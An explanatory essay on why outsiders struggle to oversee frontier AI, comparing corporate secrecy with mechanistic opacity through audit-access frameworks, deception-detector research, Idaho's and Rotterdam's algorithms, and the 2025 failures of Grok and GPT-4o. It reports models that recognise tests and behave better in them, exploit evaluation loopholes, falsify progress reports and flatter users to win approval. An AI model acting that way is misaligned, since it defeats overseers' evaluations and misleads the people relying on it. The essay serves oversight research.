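# Corporate secrecy and mechanistic opacity as obstacles to overseeing frontier AI

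## What an overseer needs to know, and two reasons it may not know it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write text and software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little human direction. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Overseeing such a model means judging, from outside the company that built it, how much risk it carries. An overseer can be a regulator with legal powers, an auditor who examines the model on someone else's behalf, an independent researcher with no legal powers, or the public, which mostly depends on what the other overseers publish.

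Suppose an overseer asks whether a model would deceive its operators, the people who run it and give it work. One reason to ask is that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so a test before release may miss a dangerous capability.

The overseer may get no answer for two reasons. The first is corporate secrecy, a developer's withholding of facts or materials that it has. For example, its engineers may have run an internal trial in which the model gave a false account of its own work, and the company may not have shared the logs. The second is mechanistic opacity, the lack of a human-understandable account of how a trained network turns inputs into outputs. In this case nobody has the answer, because even engineers who can open every file that makes up the model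 may be unable to tell what it would do in a situation they have not tried.

Secrecy and opacity both widen the oversight gap, the difference between what an overseer must know to judge a system's risk and what it can find out. They are hard to tell apart from outside, since in either case the overseer asks and learns nothing useful. But they need different remedies, because a law can make a company hand over a log but not an explanation it does not have. Whether legal access or scientific research would improve oversight more therefore depends on which obstacle accounts for more of the gap.

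### What training produces

Ordinary software does what it does because a person programmed it to. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives the example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) of a food-delivery app that lets customers leave a tip because a programmer wrote that function. His essay is an AI company's own account of why its models are different.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, represented by a number called a weight. When someone types a sentence, the computer turns it into numbers and feeds them to the first layer. In the simplest design, each unit multiplies every incoming number *a* by the weight *w* on its connection, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function *f* to the sum. Its output, *f*(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ), goes to the next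 layer. These intermediate values, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay the same after training.

Training sets the weights, which start out random, so the network's first outputs are gibberish. The developer runs the network on examples from a very large dataset, typically having it predict the next piece of a text, and measures the error. An algorithm then works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes it. After an enormous number of repetitions, the predictions become good. Further training pushes the model towards the answers the developer wants, but nobody at any stage writes down a rule for when the model should tell the truth.

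A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and the code to run it can try the model on any input, record every activation and alter any weight to see what happens. But they lack a way to translate the numbers into terms people understand. Amodei's co-founder Chris Olah likes to say that these systems are "grown more than they are built". No single weight stands for a fact or a policy, and individual units are only slightly easier to interpret. Amodei recounts that his team found some units that responded to one recognisable concept, but that the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated ones. This happens because a network can represent more concepts than it has units if it spreads each concept over many units, which researchers call superposition.

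That essay dates from April 2025, and the situation has not fundamentally changed since. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published the day after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, reported that developers still admit they do not fully understand their systems and have set up divisions to interpret them. Opacity also loses the companies business, which is a reason not to dismiss these admissions as a way of making a product sound impressive. Amodei notes that it keeps models out of mortgage assessment, where the law requires an explanation for each decision.

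Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and activations. One of its main tools, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time. People can label some of these features. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for hedging or hesitating. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case those 30 million were at most 3 per cent of the total. Researchers have also traced some circuits, which are groups of features that act in sequence. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which together with "capital" triggers one for Austin. This circuit explains how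 the model reaches its answer, but when Amodei wrote his essay, Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected that a model contains millions.

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is another output, and it may not faithfully reflect the computation in the model's activations, even though it reads like an account of how the model reached its conclusion. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) cites evidence that when language models are asked to explain their decisions, their explanations tend not to match their actual reasoning. That evidence concerns explanations given on request, so it does not settle how far to trust a chain of thought. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) is more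 favourable. It accepts the chain of thought as a sound basis for labelling the behaviour of current models, and doubts only that it will remain a complete solution. An overseer should want to read the chain of thought, but finding no deceit in it is still weak evidence that the model would not deceive.

### Burrell's three forms of opacity

Before frontier AI existed, Jenna Burrell distinguished between what an institution conceals and what nobody can follow. *How the Machine "Thinks"*, her 2016 article about algorithms that sort people and messages, such as credit scores and spam filters, describes three forms of opacity. In the first, a company or government deliberately conceals how its system works. The second comes from technical illiteracy: most people cannot read code, so publishing it would not help them understand the system. The third comes from machine learning itself and its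 scale, with so many examples, and so many properties of each, that no person could follow the resulting rules.

*What's happening inside the black box* (2016), a blog post summarizing Burrell's article, points out that people created the secrecy and can end it, by changing the laws that protect it or by appointing auditors to inspect systems on the public's behalf. Two obstacles are that a system is worth less if competitors can copy it and easier to game if everyone knows how it works. Frontier developers can also argue that a thief or saboteur could misuse the weights. Education would reduce technical illiteracy, as would journalists who can explain technical matters. Neither law nor education addresses the third form, mechanistic opacity, and the post concludes that the only remedy is to redesign systems so that they do not rely on opaque mechanisms. That was a reasonable view in 2016,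 but interpretability now offers another approach, which is to leave the system as it is and try to explain it afterwards, though so far it has explained only fragments.

Burrell's second form of opacity, technical illiteracy, matters least for frontier models. A regulator whose staff cannot read code can hire people who can, and auditors and researchers in this field can already read it. The first and third forms, which correspond to corporate secrecy and mechanistic opacity, stop even a competent overseer.

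*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) adapts her scheme, and two of its refinements apply here. First, secrecy can cover the existence of a system as well as its operation. A frontier developer may use a model internally for months before outsiders hear of it, and until then they cannot ask to inspect it. Second, Selbst and Barocas distinguish models that people cannot describe from models that people can describe but that rest on statistical patterns no one finds intuitive. An overseer who knew exactly which features had preceded a false statement might still not know whether to be alarmed. Selbst and Barocas conclude that one must also look at how the model was developed: which alternatives the developer considered, under what constraints, and with how much care. Because these are facts about people and decisions, even a complete account of the network's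 mechanism would leave an overseer needing information that only the company can provide.

### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

Casper and colleagues classify audits by the kind of access the auditor has. Black-box access lets the auditor only send inputs and see outputs. An overseer interested in deception could use it to give a model an impossible task, ask for a progress report, and count how often the report claims success. A single false report would prove that the model can produce them, but the auditor could not rule them out even after a thousand honest reports, because the possible inputs are practically unlimited and the auditor has to guess which of them matter.

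*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that any audit should have. It argues, correctly, that this access yields evidence about the actual system instead of a description of it, and that the auditor needs no theory of how the system works internally. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That claim is now harder to defend because it assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives reason to doubt.

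White-box access means access to a model's weights and activations, with the ability to run experiments on them. Casper and colleagues illustrate it with flattery, using the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples of the model's answers. With white-box access, the auditor can train a probe, a small model meant to predict from the activations whether the user seems conservative or liberal. If no probe can do this, the larger model probably has no such information to act on, which is stronger evidence against tailoring than any number of even-handed answers. It is still not proof, since the information might be present in a form the probe was too simple to detect. White-box access also permits fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that can bring out abilities suppressed by earlier training.

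Developers can grant such access without giving away a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe letting auditors remotely run any analysis they like on the company's servers, or having them work on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. They admit that nobody has yet designed a remote interface that is at once secure, flexible and comprehensive.

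Outside-the-box access covers information about how a model was made and used: data, code, documents, logs, internal test results and staff. If an auditor learns that the people who rated a model's answers during training were an unrepresentative group, the auditor knows which biases to test for. An auditor investigating deception might learn that raters had no way to check the model's reports and rewarded those that sounded successful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would add incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. Outside-the-box access does not replace white-box access, because an auditor needs the weights to run experiments on the network, but it can provide information that the weights do not contain, such as the minutes of the meeting that approved the release.

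### Withheld, undiscovered and currently undiscoverable facts

Knowing what access an overseer has does not tell us whether the missing answer exists anywhere. For that, one has to sort the missing facts themselves:

- Withheld facts are those that the developer knows and outsiders do not.
- Undiscovered facts are those that nobody yet knows but which existing methods could establish, given access.
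- Currently undiscoverable facts are those that no existing method can establish, even with full access.

The question about deception involves all these kinds of fact. If the developer has already caught the model falsifying a report in an internal trial, that is a withheld fact. How often the model would falsify reports after a little fine-tuning, or on inputs found by an attack algorithm with white-box access, may be undiscovered. Methods for finding out exist, but perhaps nobody has applied them to this model. Whether the model would try to mislead its operators in circumstances unlike any test is probably undiscoverable at present.

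Smith and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, explain why the last of these is so hard. They consider a deception detector, which could flag deceptive intent without waiting for deceptive behaviour. Before anyone could trust such a detector, they would have to test it on cases already known to be deceptive or honest. The paper defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring something about, so labelling a case correctly requires a claim about what the model believes and wants. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice says false things, but it may be doing no more than a dog that whines at the door because whining has led to the garden before. Other test cases put the model in a fictional scene that encourages lying, so it is unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or playing a part. In others, the prompt seems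 to change what the model takes to be true, so an apparent lie may be an honest mistake.

A dog that keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner is probably acting from habit, and researchers can make progress by varying a model's situation in similar ways. Smith and colleagues think such experiments are valuable but conclude that researchers still lack examples they can label with confidence. They also allow for a worse possibility, that for current models the question of belief and intent is underdetermined. If so, some of the facts about belief and intent that seem undiscoverable do not exist.

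How a fact is classed depends a good deal on how the overseer phrases the question. "Does the model intend to deceive?" may have no answer today, but anyone with the model and its logs could find out how often it reports success on a task that the logs show it failed. An overseer that finds the second question sufficient depends much less on scientific progress, although it gives up some assurance about situations outside the test.

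Access deals with the first two classes. Disclosure reveals withheld facts, and white-box access lets outsiders establish undiscovered ones. Neither helps when no method exists for establishing a fact. That requires research, above all on interpretability, and access rules don't determine how quickly it progresses. Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he bet that within five to ten years it would become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced models. He also opposed legally requiring companies to examine their models in this way, arguing that nobody yet knows what the law should ask for, but he supported requiring them to disclose their safety practices. Anthropic would be subject to either rule, so he has a stake in the matter, but his argument is hard to fault for facts that nobody can yet discover.

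Even so, better interpretability methods would not by themselves inform anyone outside the company. These methods work on weights and activations, and Casper and colleagues list them among the techniques that neither black-box access nor the limited internal information they call grey-box access permits. Suppose Anthropic developed a reliable deception detector tomorrow. Its staff could then find out whether its newest model deceives, which nobody could have discovered before. If they ran the detector and kept the result inside the company, a regulator with black-box access would know no more than before, but now because Anthropic was withholding the answer. Anthropic could also decide not to run the detector, and the fact would then stay undiscovered by the company's choice.

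## Government algorithms: what disclosure revealed in Idaho and Rotterdam

Two government algorithms show how much an outsider can learn from an owner's files. The US state of Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for disabled adults, and the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Both are far simpler than a frontier model. The Idaho formula was readable to anyone who had it, but someone with the Rotterdam model could run it without being able to read it in any useful sense.

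### Idaho's budget formula

Medicaid is the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. In Idaho it pays for adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. About 3,600 people were in this program when the dispute began. Every year an assessor records each person's needs on a form, and software converts the answers into a budget that caps the services they can receive.

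The software computed a weighted sum. It began with a constant *c* and added or subtracted an amount for each answer, so the budget was *c* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, where each *x* is an answer and each *w* is its weight in dollars. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2014) gives one woman's figures. Her constant was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and adjusted for her other answers in the same way. A single unit in a neural network does much the same arithmetic.

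In July 2011 the state revised the formula. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a ruling of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, the state changed the weights and dropped some variables, including whether the person needed help with mobility. It also cut the constant from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75 when it gave living situation its own weight. Many budgets fell that autumn, and the notices gave the new figure but no reason for the cut.

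One man's disability budget fell from $52,000 to $34,000. His lawyer was Ritchie Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho. In *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, Eppink (2023) told a US Senate committee that he wrote to ask how the state turned assessments into budgets, and its lawyers replied that the system was a "trade secret". Stanley (2017) tells the same story in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, but he got it from Eppink, so both accounts come from one lawyer on the winning side. If the state did make the claim, it was weak, because the state's own staff had devised the formula and a public agency that sets disability budgets has no competitors.

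Twelve people sued in January 2012. Within a few weeks, according to Eppink, the judge ordered the state to disclose the system, which turned out to be a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet with its formulas in hidden cells. By March the state had agreed to an injunction that restored the plaintiffs' earlier budgets until it could give proper notice of any cut. The 2014 order extended that protection to everyone in the programme. It also entitled them to unredacted copies of every version of the spreadsheet and to the data behind the formula, and let any member of the public request the same material.

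Reading the formula told the plaintiffs how the state had arrived at each budget, but not whether the weights were any good. For that they needed the underlying data and three experts, who cost more than $40,000. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) sets out what emerged. The state had started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010 and thrown out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had a Medicaid number that matched nothing in the state's systems, and others had missing or unbelievable entries, such as a budget of $24 million. In the end the statistical software could use 733 records, or 21 per cent of the original set. (The court put the unused share at 66 per cent, which is roughly right only if one leaves out the first 1,300.)

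The state replied that 733 records were still enough, which might have been a fair answer if it had lost the others at random. But its own analyst found that the region around Caldwell was substantially under-represented, and he attributed this to a change in record-keeping there.

State officials estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 per cent of participants too little, or hundreds of people. When the state still let staff review budgets by hand, they raised 62 per cent of those they reviewed. People with the worst budgets were presumably the most likely to ask for a review, so this doesn't show that 62 per cent of all budgets were too low. But the state had never counted how many were. One manager testified that the state had always intended to test the tool regularly and had stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit began.

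Nobody at the agency could explain the cuts either. Eppink asked officials under oath who knew why the new formula had reduced some budgets so severely, and each named a colleague until the answers went in a circle. The state could have remedied this ignorance. It had withheld the formula, and nobody had yet discovered how badly it served people, but statisticians could investigate that with ordinary methods once they had the files. Secrecy, rather than mechanistic opacity, was therefore the main obstacle in Idaho, even though the state did not understand what it was keeping secret.

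In 2016 the judge ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. He ordered the state to draw up plans to improve the tool, test it regularly and make appeals workable. He did not say how to repair the formula, because the two sides' experts disagreed about that, and the repair has taken much longer than the disclosure. The state agreed to a settlement in 2016 but had yet to introduce a fair replacement, according to the ACLU of Idaho's case page *K.W. v. Armstrong*, last updated in November 2025.

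### Rotterdam's fraud model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, the city gave each of them a fraud-risk score between 0 and 1, using a model that the consulting firm Accenture had helped build. It investigated roughly the 1,000 highest scorers each year. Some investigations involved home visits in which officials reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

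The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' impressions of a person. It consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree applied up to nine yes-or-no tests to a person's data, with each result determining the next test, and ended in a number. During training, the software fitted each new tree to correct the errors of the previous ones. The model scored a person by combining the 500 numbers and scaling the result.

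Statistical software produced both Idaho's weights and Rotterdam's model, but Idaho's formula was readable because it was a sum. A given answer added the same amount to anyone's budget, and a participant could check the list line by line. In Rotterdam, the effect of an answer depended on the other answers.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the model with the magazine *WIRED*. It reports that it made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries and that, of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). The city first sent the source code, the list of variables and its own evaluations of the model, and after months of negotiation it sent the trained model file. It refused to release the training data on privacy grounds, although a Pulitzer Center article on the investigation lists that data among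 the things Rotterdam handed over. The city instead sent charts summarising each variable, but the reporters found that the file containing the charts also held real rows of data, without names. The city confirmed that it had included these rows by mistake. The reporters kept the data for their analysis, so some of their findings depended on that mistake.

They ran two tests on each variable. Let *d* = 1 mean that the model rates a person as high risk, which the reporters, like the city, defined as a score in the top 10 per cent. Let *G* = 1 mean that the person belongs to some group, such as women. The first test, statistical parity, asks whether the two groups are equally likely to get a high-risk rating:

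P(*d* = 1 | *G* = 1) = P(*d* = 1 | *G* = 0)

Women might fail this test simply because the women in the data were younger. The second test, controlled statistical parity, therefore holds a person's other characteristics *C* fixed:

P(*d* = 1 | *G* = 1, *C* = *c*) = P(*d* = 1 | *G* = 0, *C* = *c*)

To apply it, the reporters made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and to female in the other, and ran both through the model. Any difference between a person's two scores had to come from the gender entry. They repeated the tests on synthetic data, in case the results were specific to the people in the model's training data. They also tried other thresholds for high risk and got similar results.

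*Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the Pulitzer Center's copy of the two newsrooms' story, reports that parents were a little more than twice as likely as non-parents to get a high-risk rating. People who had not passed a Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to get one as those who had. Being young raised scores more than any other attribute. The training data explained a good deal of the age effect, because it included only 52 people under 27 when about 880 were needed to match the welfare population.

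The reporters also changed one typical recipient's profile step by step. A 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked 16,815th out of 30,000, and anyone above 27,000 was at risk of investigation. Making him a woman moved the rank up 4,542 places, and giving her two children added another 2,134. A recent break-up after a long relationship added 3,267, and trouble paying bills added 1,959. Only the last change took her past 27,000. In a second example, the man became an Arabic-speaking migrant living with roommates in a largely migrant neighbourhood, and he passed 27,000 only when the reporters added his caseworker's doubt about whether he would find a job.

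The reporters could not say in general how much any one attribute contributed to a score. Anyone with the file can follow a person through all 500 trees and reproduce the score exactly, but the result is 500 numbers, each depending on up to nine answers, which hardly explains the score. Being male could raise one person's score and lower another's, because men and women went down different branches with different questions. The 4,542-place difference for being a woman therefore applies only to this man at this step. If the reporters had changed gender last instead of first, the figure might have been quite different.

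Other gaps came from the city's secrecy, the public-sector equivalent of corporate secrecy, rather than from the trees. When the reporters asked whether investigators had found more fraud in the groups that scored higher, the city declined to say. It also gave no detailed account of how it had selected the people in the training data. If it had investigated men at random but women mostly on tip-offs, the model could have learned to associate women with fraud even if women broke the rules no more often. So the reporters could show that the model rated some groups as riskier, but not whether those groups had a worse record.

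Rotterdam already knew about some of this. Its code included a test for whether the model flagged certain groups too often. The city said it never ran that test but did run similar checks, which showed that some groups were over-represented. It removed a few variables and kept using the model, then suspended it in late 2021 after a critical outside review. The reporters published their audit in March 2023, more than a year after the suspension. The audit let the public check the city's assurances, including a councillor's statement in 2021 that neither the input nor the output was biased.

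The reporters learned all this without a full account of the model's mechanism, which they didn't need for a question about average outputs. They had the model file, but their parity tests only fed in data and read off scores, which anyone with black-box access could also do. Disclosure mattered because the reporters learned which 315 inputs to vary, got realistic profiles to vary them on, and found things that querying could not have revealed, such as the 52 young people.

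### What changes with a frontier model

Some audits of frontier models could follow Rotterdam's method almost unchanged. If an employer used a frontier model to score job applications, an auditor could take a few thousand real applications, make two copies of each that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare the scores. This test would work on a model of any size because it doesn't depend on how the model works. Explaining a single score is harder for a larger model. Rotterdam's model contained at most 4,500 yes-or-no questions, and the reporters still could not say in general how much being a woman added to a score. A frontier model has at least tens of millions of features.

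The employer's case is easy because the task is fixed. Rotterdam's model did one job for a known population, and its output was a number with a known consequence. People use a frontier model for almost anything they can put into words, so there is no list of 315 inputs to work through, as there was in Rotterdam, and no population that the inputs represent. The output is often a long text or a series of actions, and someone has to decide what counts as a bad one. An auditor can define the inputs, the population and a bad output for one use, but a regulator can learn little from the result about other uses.

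Averages are also the wrong measure for some of the most serious risks. The reporters had data on about 12,700 people, enough to show that parents score higher. But if a model sabotaged its operators' work once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 12,700 independent tasks would have an 88 per cent chance of finding nothing, even though a model that performs millions of tasks would do it many times.

Context makes the sampling harder still. In Rotterdam, the model's only input was one row of data. A frontier model's behaviour can depend on instructions from the business deploying it, everything earlier in the conversation, and the tools it can use. Controlled parity requires holding *C* fixed, and for a frontier model *C* includes all of these. An auditor can fix *C* at one value, but a model that treats two applicants alike under one employer's instructions may treat them differently under another's.

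The reporters could also assume that the model behaved the same way in tests as in use. When they fed in an invented single mother, the model could not score her differently from a real one with the same data. A frontier model may recognise a test and behave better in it, in which case a larger sample only makes the auditor more confident of the wrong figure. Logs of real use would help, but the developer or its customers hold them, and Rotterdam's privacy objection applies more strongly to private conversations.

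The most applicable lesson for frontier AI is the value of the owner's records. Idaho's count of discarded data, Rotterdam's list of variables and the bias test Rotterdam had left unused could all be understood without a theory of how the software worked. A model also cannot distort this evidence by recognising that it is being tested. Frontier developers keep similar records of what they trained their models on, which tests they ran and what they did about the results.

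Outsiders got those records in Idaho and Rotterdam because public bodies owned them. The plaintiffs in Idaho relied on due process, which binds the government, and the reporters in Rotterdam relied on freedom-of-information law. Neither gives the public a general right to a private company's files. A frontier developer also has a stronger claim to trade secrecy than Idaho had because, unlike the state, it has competitors who would like to copy its methods.

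Idaho's lawsuit did involve one private owner, the publisher of a booklet that assessors used to score people. The publisher argued that copying would cost it sales and that people would learn to game the questions. The judge thought that a protective order limiting people to the pages they needed for an appeal could prevent most of the harm. That seems a sensible model for frontier AI too, since an auditor rarely needs to publish what it sees. But the same dispute arose again over the manual for a replacement assessment, which another publisher sold on its website for $130. Eppink told the Senate committee that this publisher would sooner withdraw from Idaho than let people on Medicaid see the manual in their appeals. A federal magistrate then ruled that the state must either disclose the manual to those who asked for it in budget appeals or find another vendor (Lutz, 2023, *Federal judge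 makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*). The court could restrict what Idaho used, but the publisher could still keep its manual secret by giving up the state as a customer. A frontier developer that sells to a government has the same option, and where its customers are private, an overseer cannot invoke due process.

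## Grok and GPT-4o in 2025: failures explained by the developers' own records

In 2025 two frontier developers published parts of their records after their chatbots failed in public. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, explained why its chatbot Grok had brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations in May and praised Hitler in July. OpenAI explained why an April update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, had made it flatter people excessively. Neither company described what had happened inside its network, but both could explain a good deal because they knew what they had changed shortly before the failures.

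### Grok in May: an unauthorised instruction

People on X, Musk's social network, can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. Along with the post, the model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company writes and users don't normally see. The company can change the replies at once by editing this prompt, without retraining the model.

On 14 May Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim for which there is no evidence. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, quotes one reply that did not mention baseball, though the question was about a pitcher's pay. The next day xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. IT-Online quotes xAI as saying the change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". According to Neowin's *Criticism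 leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), someone had made the change at about 3:15 a.m., bypassing xAI's usual review. xAI promised tighter checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

The explanation is believable, since a bot that answers a question about baseball by discussing South Africa seems to be following an instruction. But xAI did not disclose what the modification was or who made it, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports. Grok told users that its prompt required it to accept white genocide in South Africa as real. This is weak evidence, because language models often produce false statements, including about themselves. It still has some value, because in February Grok had told users that its prompt ordered it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald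 Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer then confirmed that an employee had made such a change.

Also in May, Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. xAI did not say whether the same modification was the cause, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

### Grok in July: old instructions restored by mistake

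On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Czopek reports that xAI also changed the published prompt that weekend, telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July Grok embraced the name "MechaHitler", claimed that people with Jewish surnames repeatedly appeared in extreme leftist activism, and named Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with "anti-white hate".

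xAI gave its explanation on 12 July in a thread on X, which *Groks instructies* reproduces. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated some code that feeds the bot, and the update had unintentionally added a set of old instructions to Grok's input. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 the next afternoon. xAI stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

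xAI tested which instructions mattered by running ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see whether its behaviour changes. It identified three lines, in which it had told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of the post, and that it should reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engagement above its other values and to echo hate speech already in a thread. It deleted all the old instructions, then simulated the posts that had triggered the bad replies to confirm that the problem had gone.

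Engineers could do all of this by editing the input and running the model again, without a theory of how the network works. But xAI published no figures, so readers cannot tell how often Grok produced antisemitic replies with and without each line.

### What outsiders could check about Grok

The published prompts allowed outsiders to test how xAI's instructions affected Grok's answers. Reporters at the *New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok through its programming interface (API), using system prompts from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that Grok, asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, declined to answer under the 16 May prompt but named the left under the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, although about a third had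 moved to the left, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. These results are good evidence that the instructions shifted Grok's politics.

The published prompt file was much less useful for explaining the posts of 8 July, because the bot had been running on instructions that were not in it. The software blogger Willison noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about not being afraid to offend appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Outsiders learned of the line only when xAI chose to mention it.

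The faulty update that xAI blames for Grok's antisemitic posts cannot explain how the antisemitism began. *Did You Try ‘Improved’ Grok?* (Amin, 2025) reported that Grok had blamed "Jewish execs" at 8:26 am Indian time on 7 July, about 27 hours before the update. *Musk’s AI repeats antisemitic trope that Jews ‘control Hollywood’*, in Jewish News, quotes Grok's claim that Jewish executives "still dominate leadership in major studios". eWeek notes that in June Grok had called claims of Jewish control antisemitic. The user had asked a leading question, and the reply was milder than praise for Hitler, so xAI may be right about the worst posts.

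Musk also complicated the claim that the model was not at fault. On the day of xAI's thread, he posted that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). Both statements could be true if the old instructions set off the posts and training had left the model prone to write them. In xAI's favour, the blogger thezvi found no reports of similar behaviour in the private version of Grok, which runs in a different configuration (*No, Grok, No*).

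### GPT-4o: how an update learned to flatter

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback from users. It published a second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May, admitting that the update had not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Willison, in a post with the same title, welcomed the second account and called the first "relatively thin".

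OpenAI first trains an update on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether users like it. OpenAI does not give a formula for combining them, but a simple one would be *R* = *λ*₁*r*₁ + … + *λ*ₙ*r*ₙ, where each *r* is the score from one signal and each *λ* is that signal's weight.

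The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which could change the kind of answer that training favours. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.50. If each signal counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

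OpenAI believed that the changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The changes also included new ways of using memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the combination might have caused the sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared datasets, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and OpenAI had just added the same kind of signal to training, so a model that had learned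 to win approval by flattery could be expected to do well.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it decided to launch the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It did not announce the update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had contained too little information.

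OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Outsiders could not inspect the emergency prompt as they could Grok's. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI still published no system prompts for its frontier systems.

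### Causes without mechanisms

Both companies gave causal explanations, each identifying a change without which it believed the failure would not have happened. A mechanistic explanation would instead describe the computation by which the network produced the bad replies. A sheep breeder can explain why her flock has thick wool by listing the rams she chose, without knowing which genes changed. OpenAI's account similarly explains the model's flattery by what the company rewarded during training.

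The training history does not show what the network learned. It might have learned one general tendency to please, which would affect both medical advice and comments on a business plan, or many separate habits that earned approval. An overseer would want to know which, because a general tendency could show up in uses that nobody had tested. The history also does not show whether the restored version had the same tendency in a weaker form.

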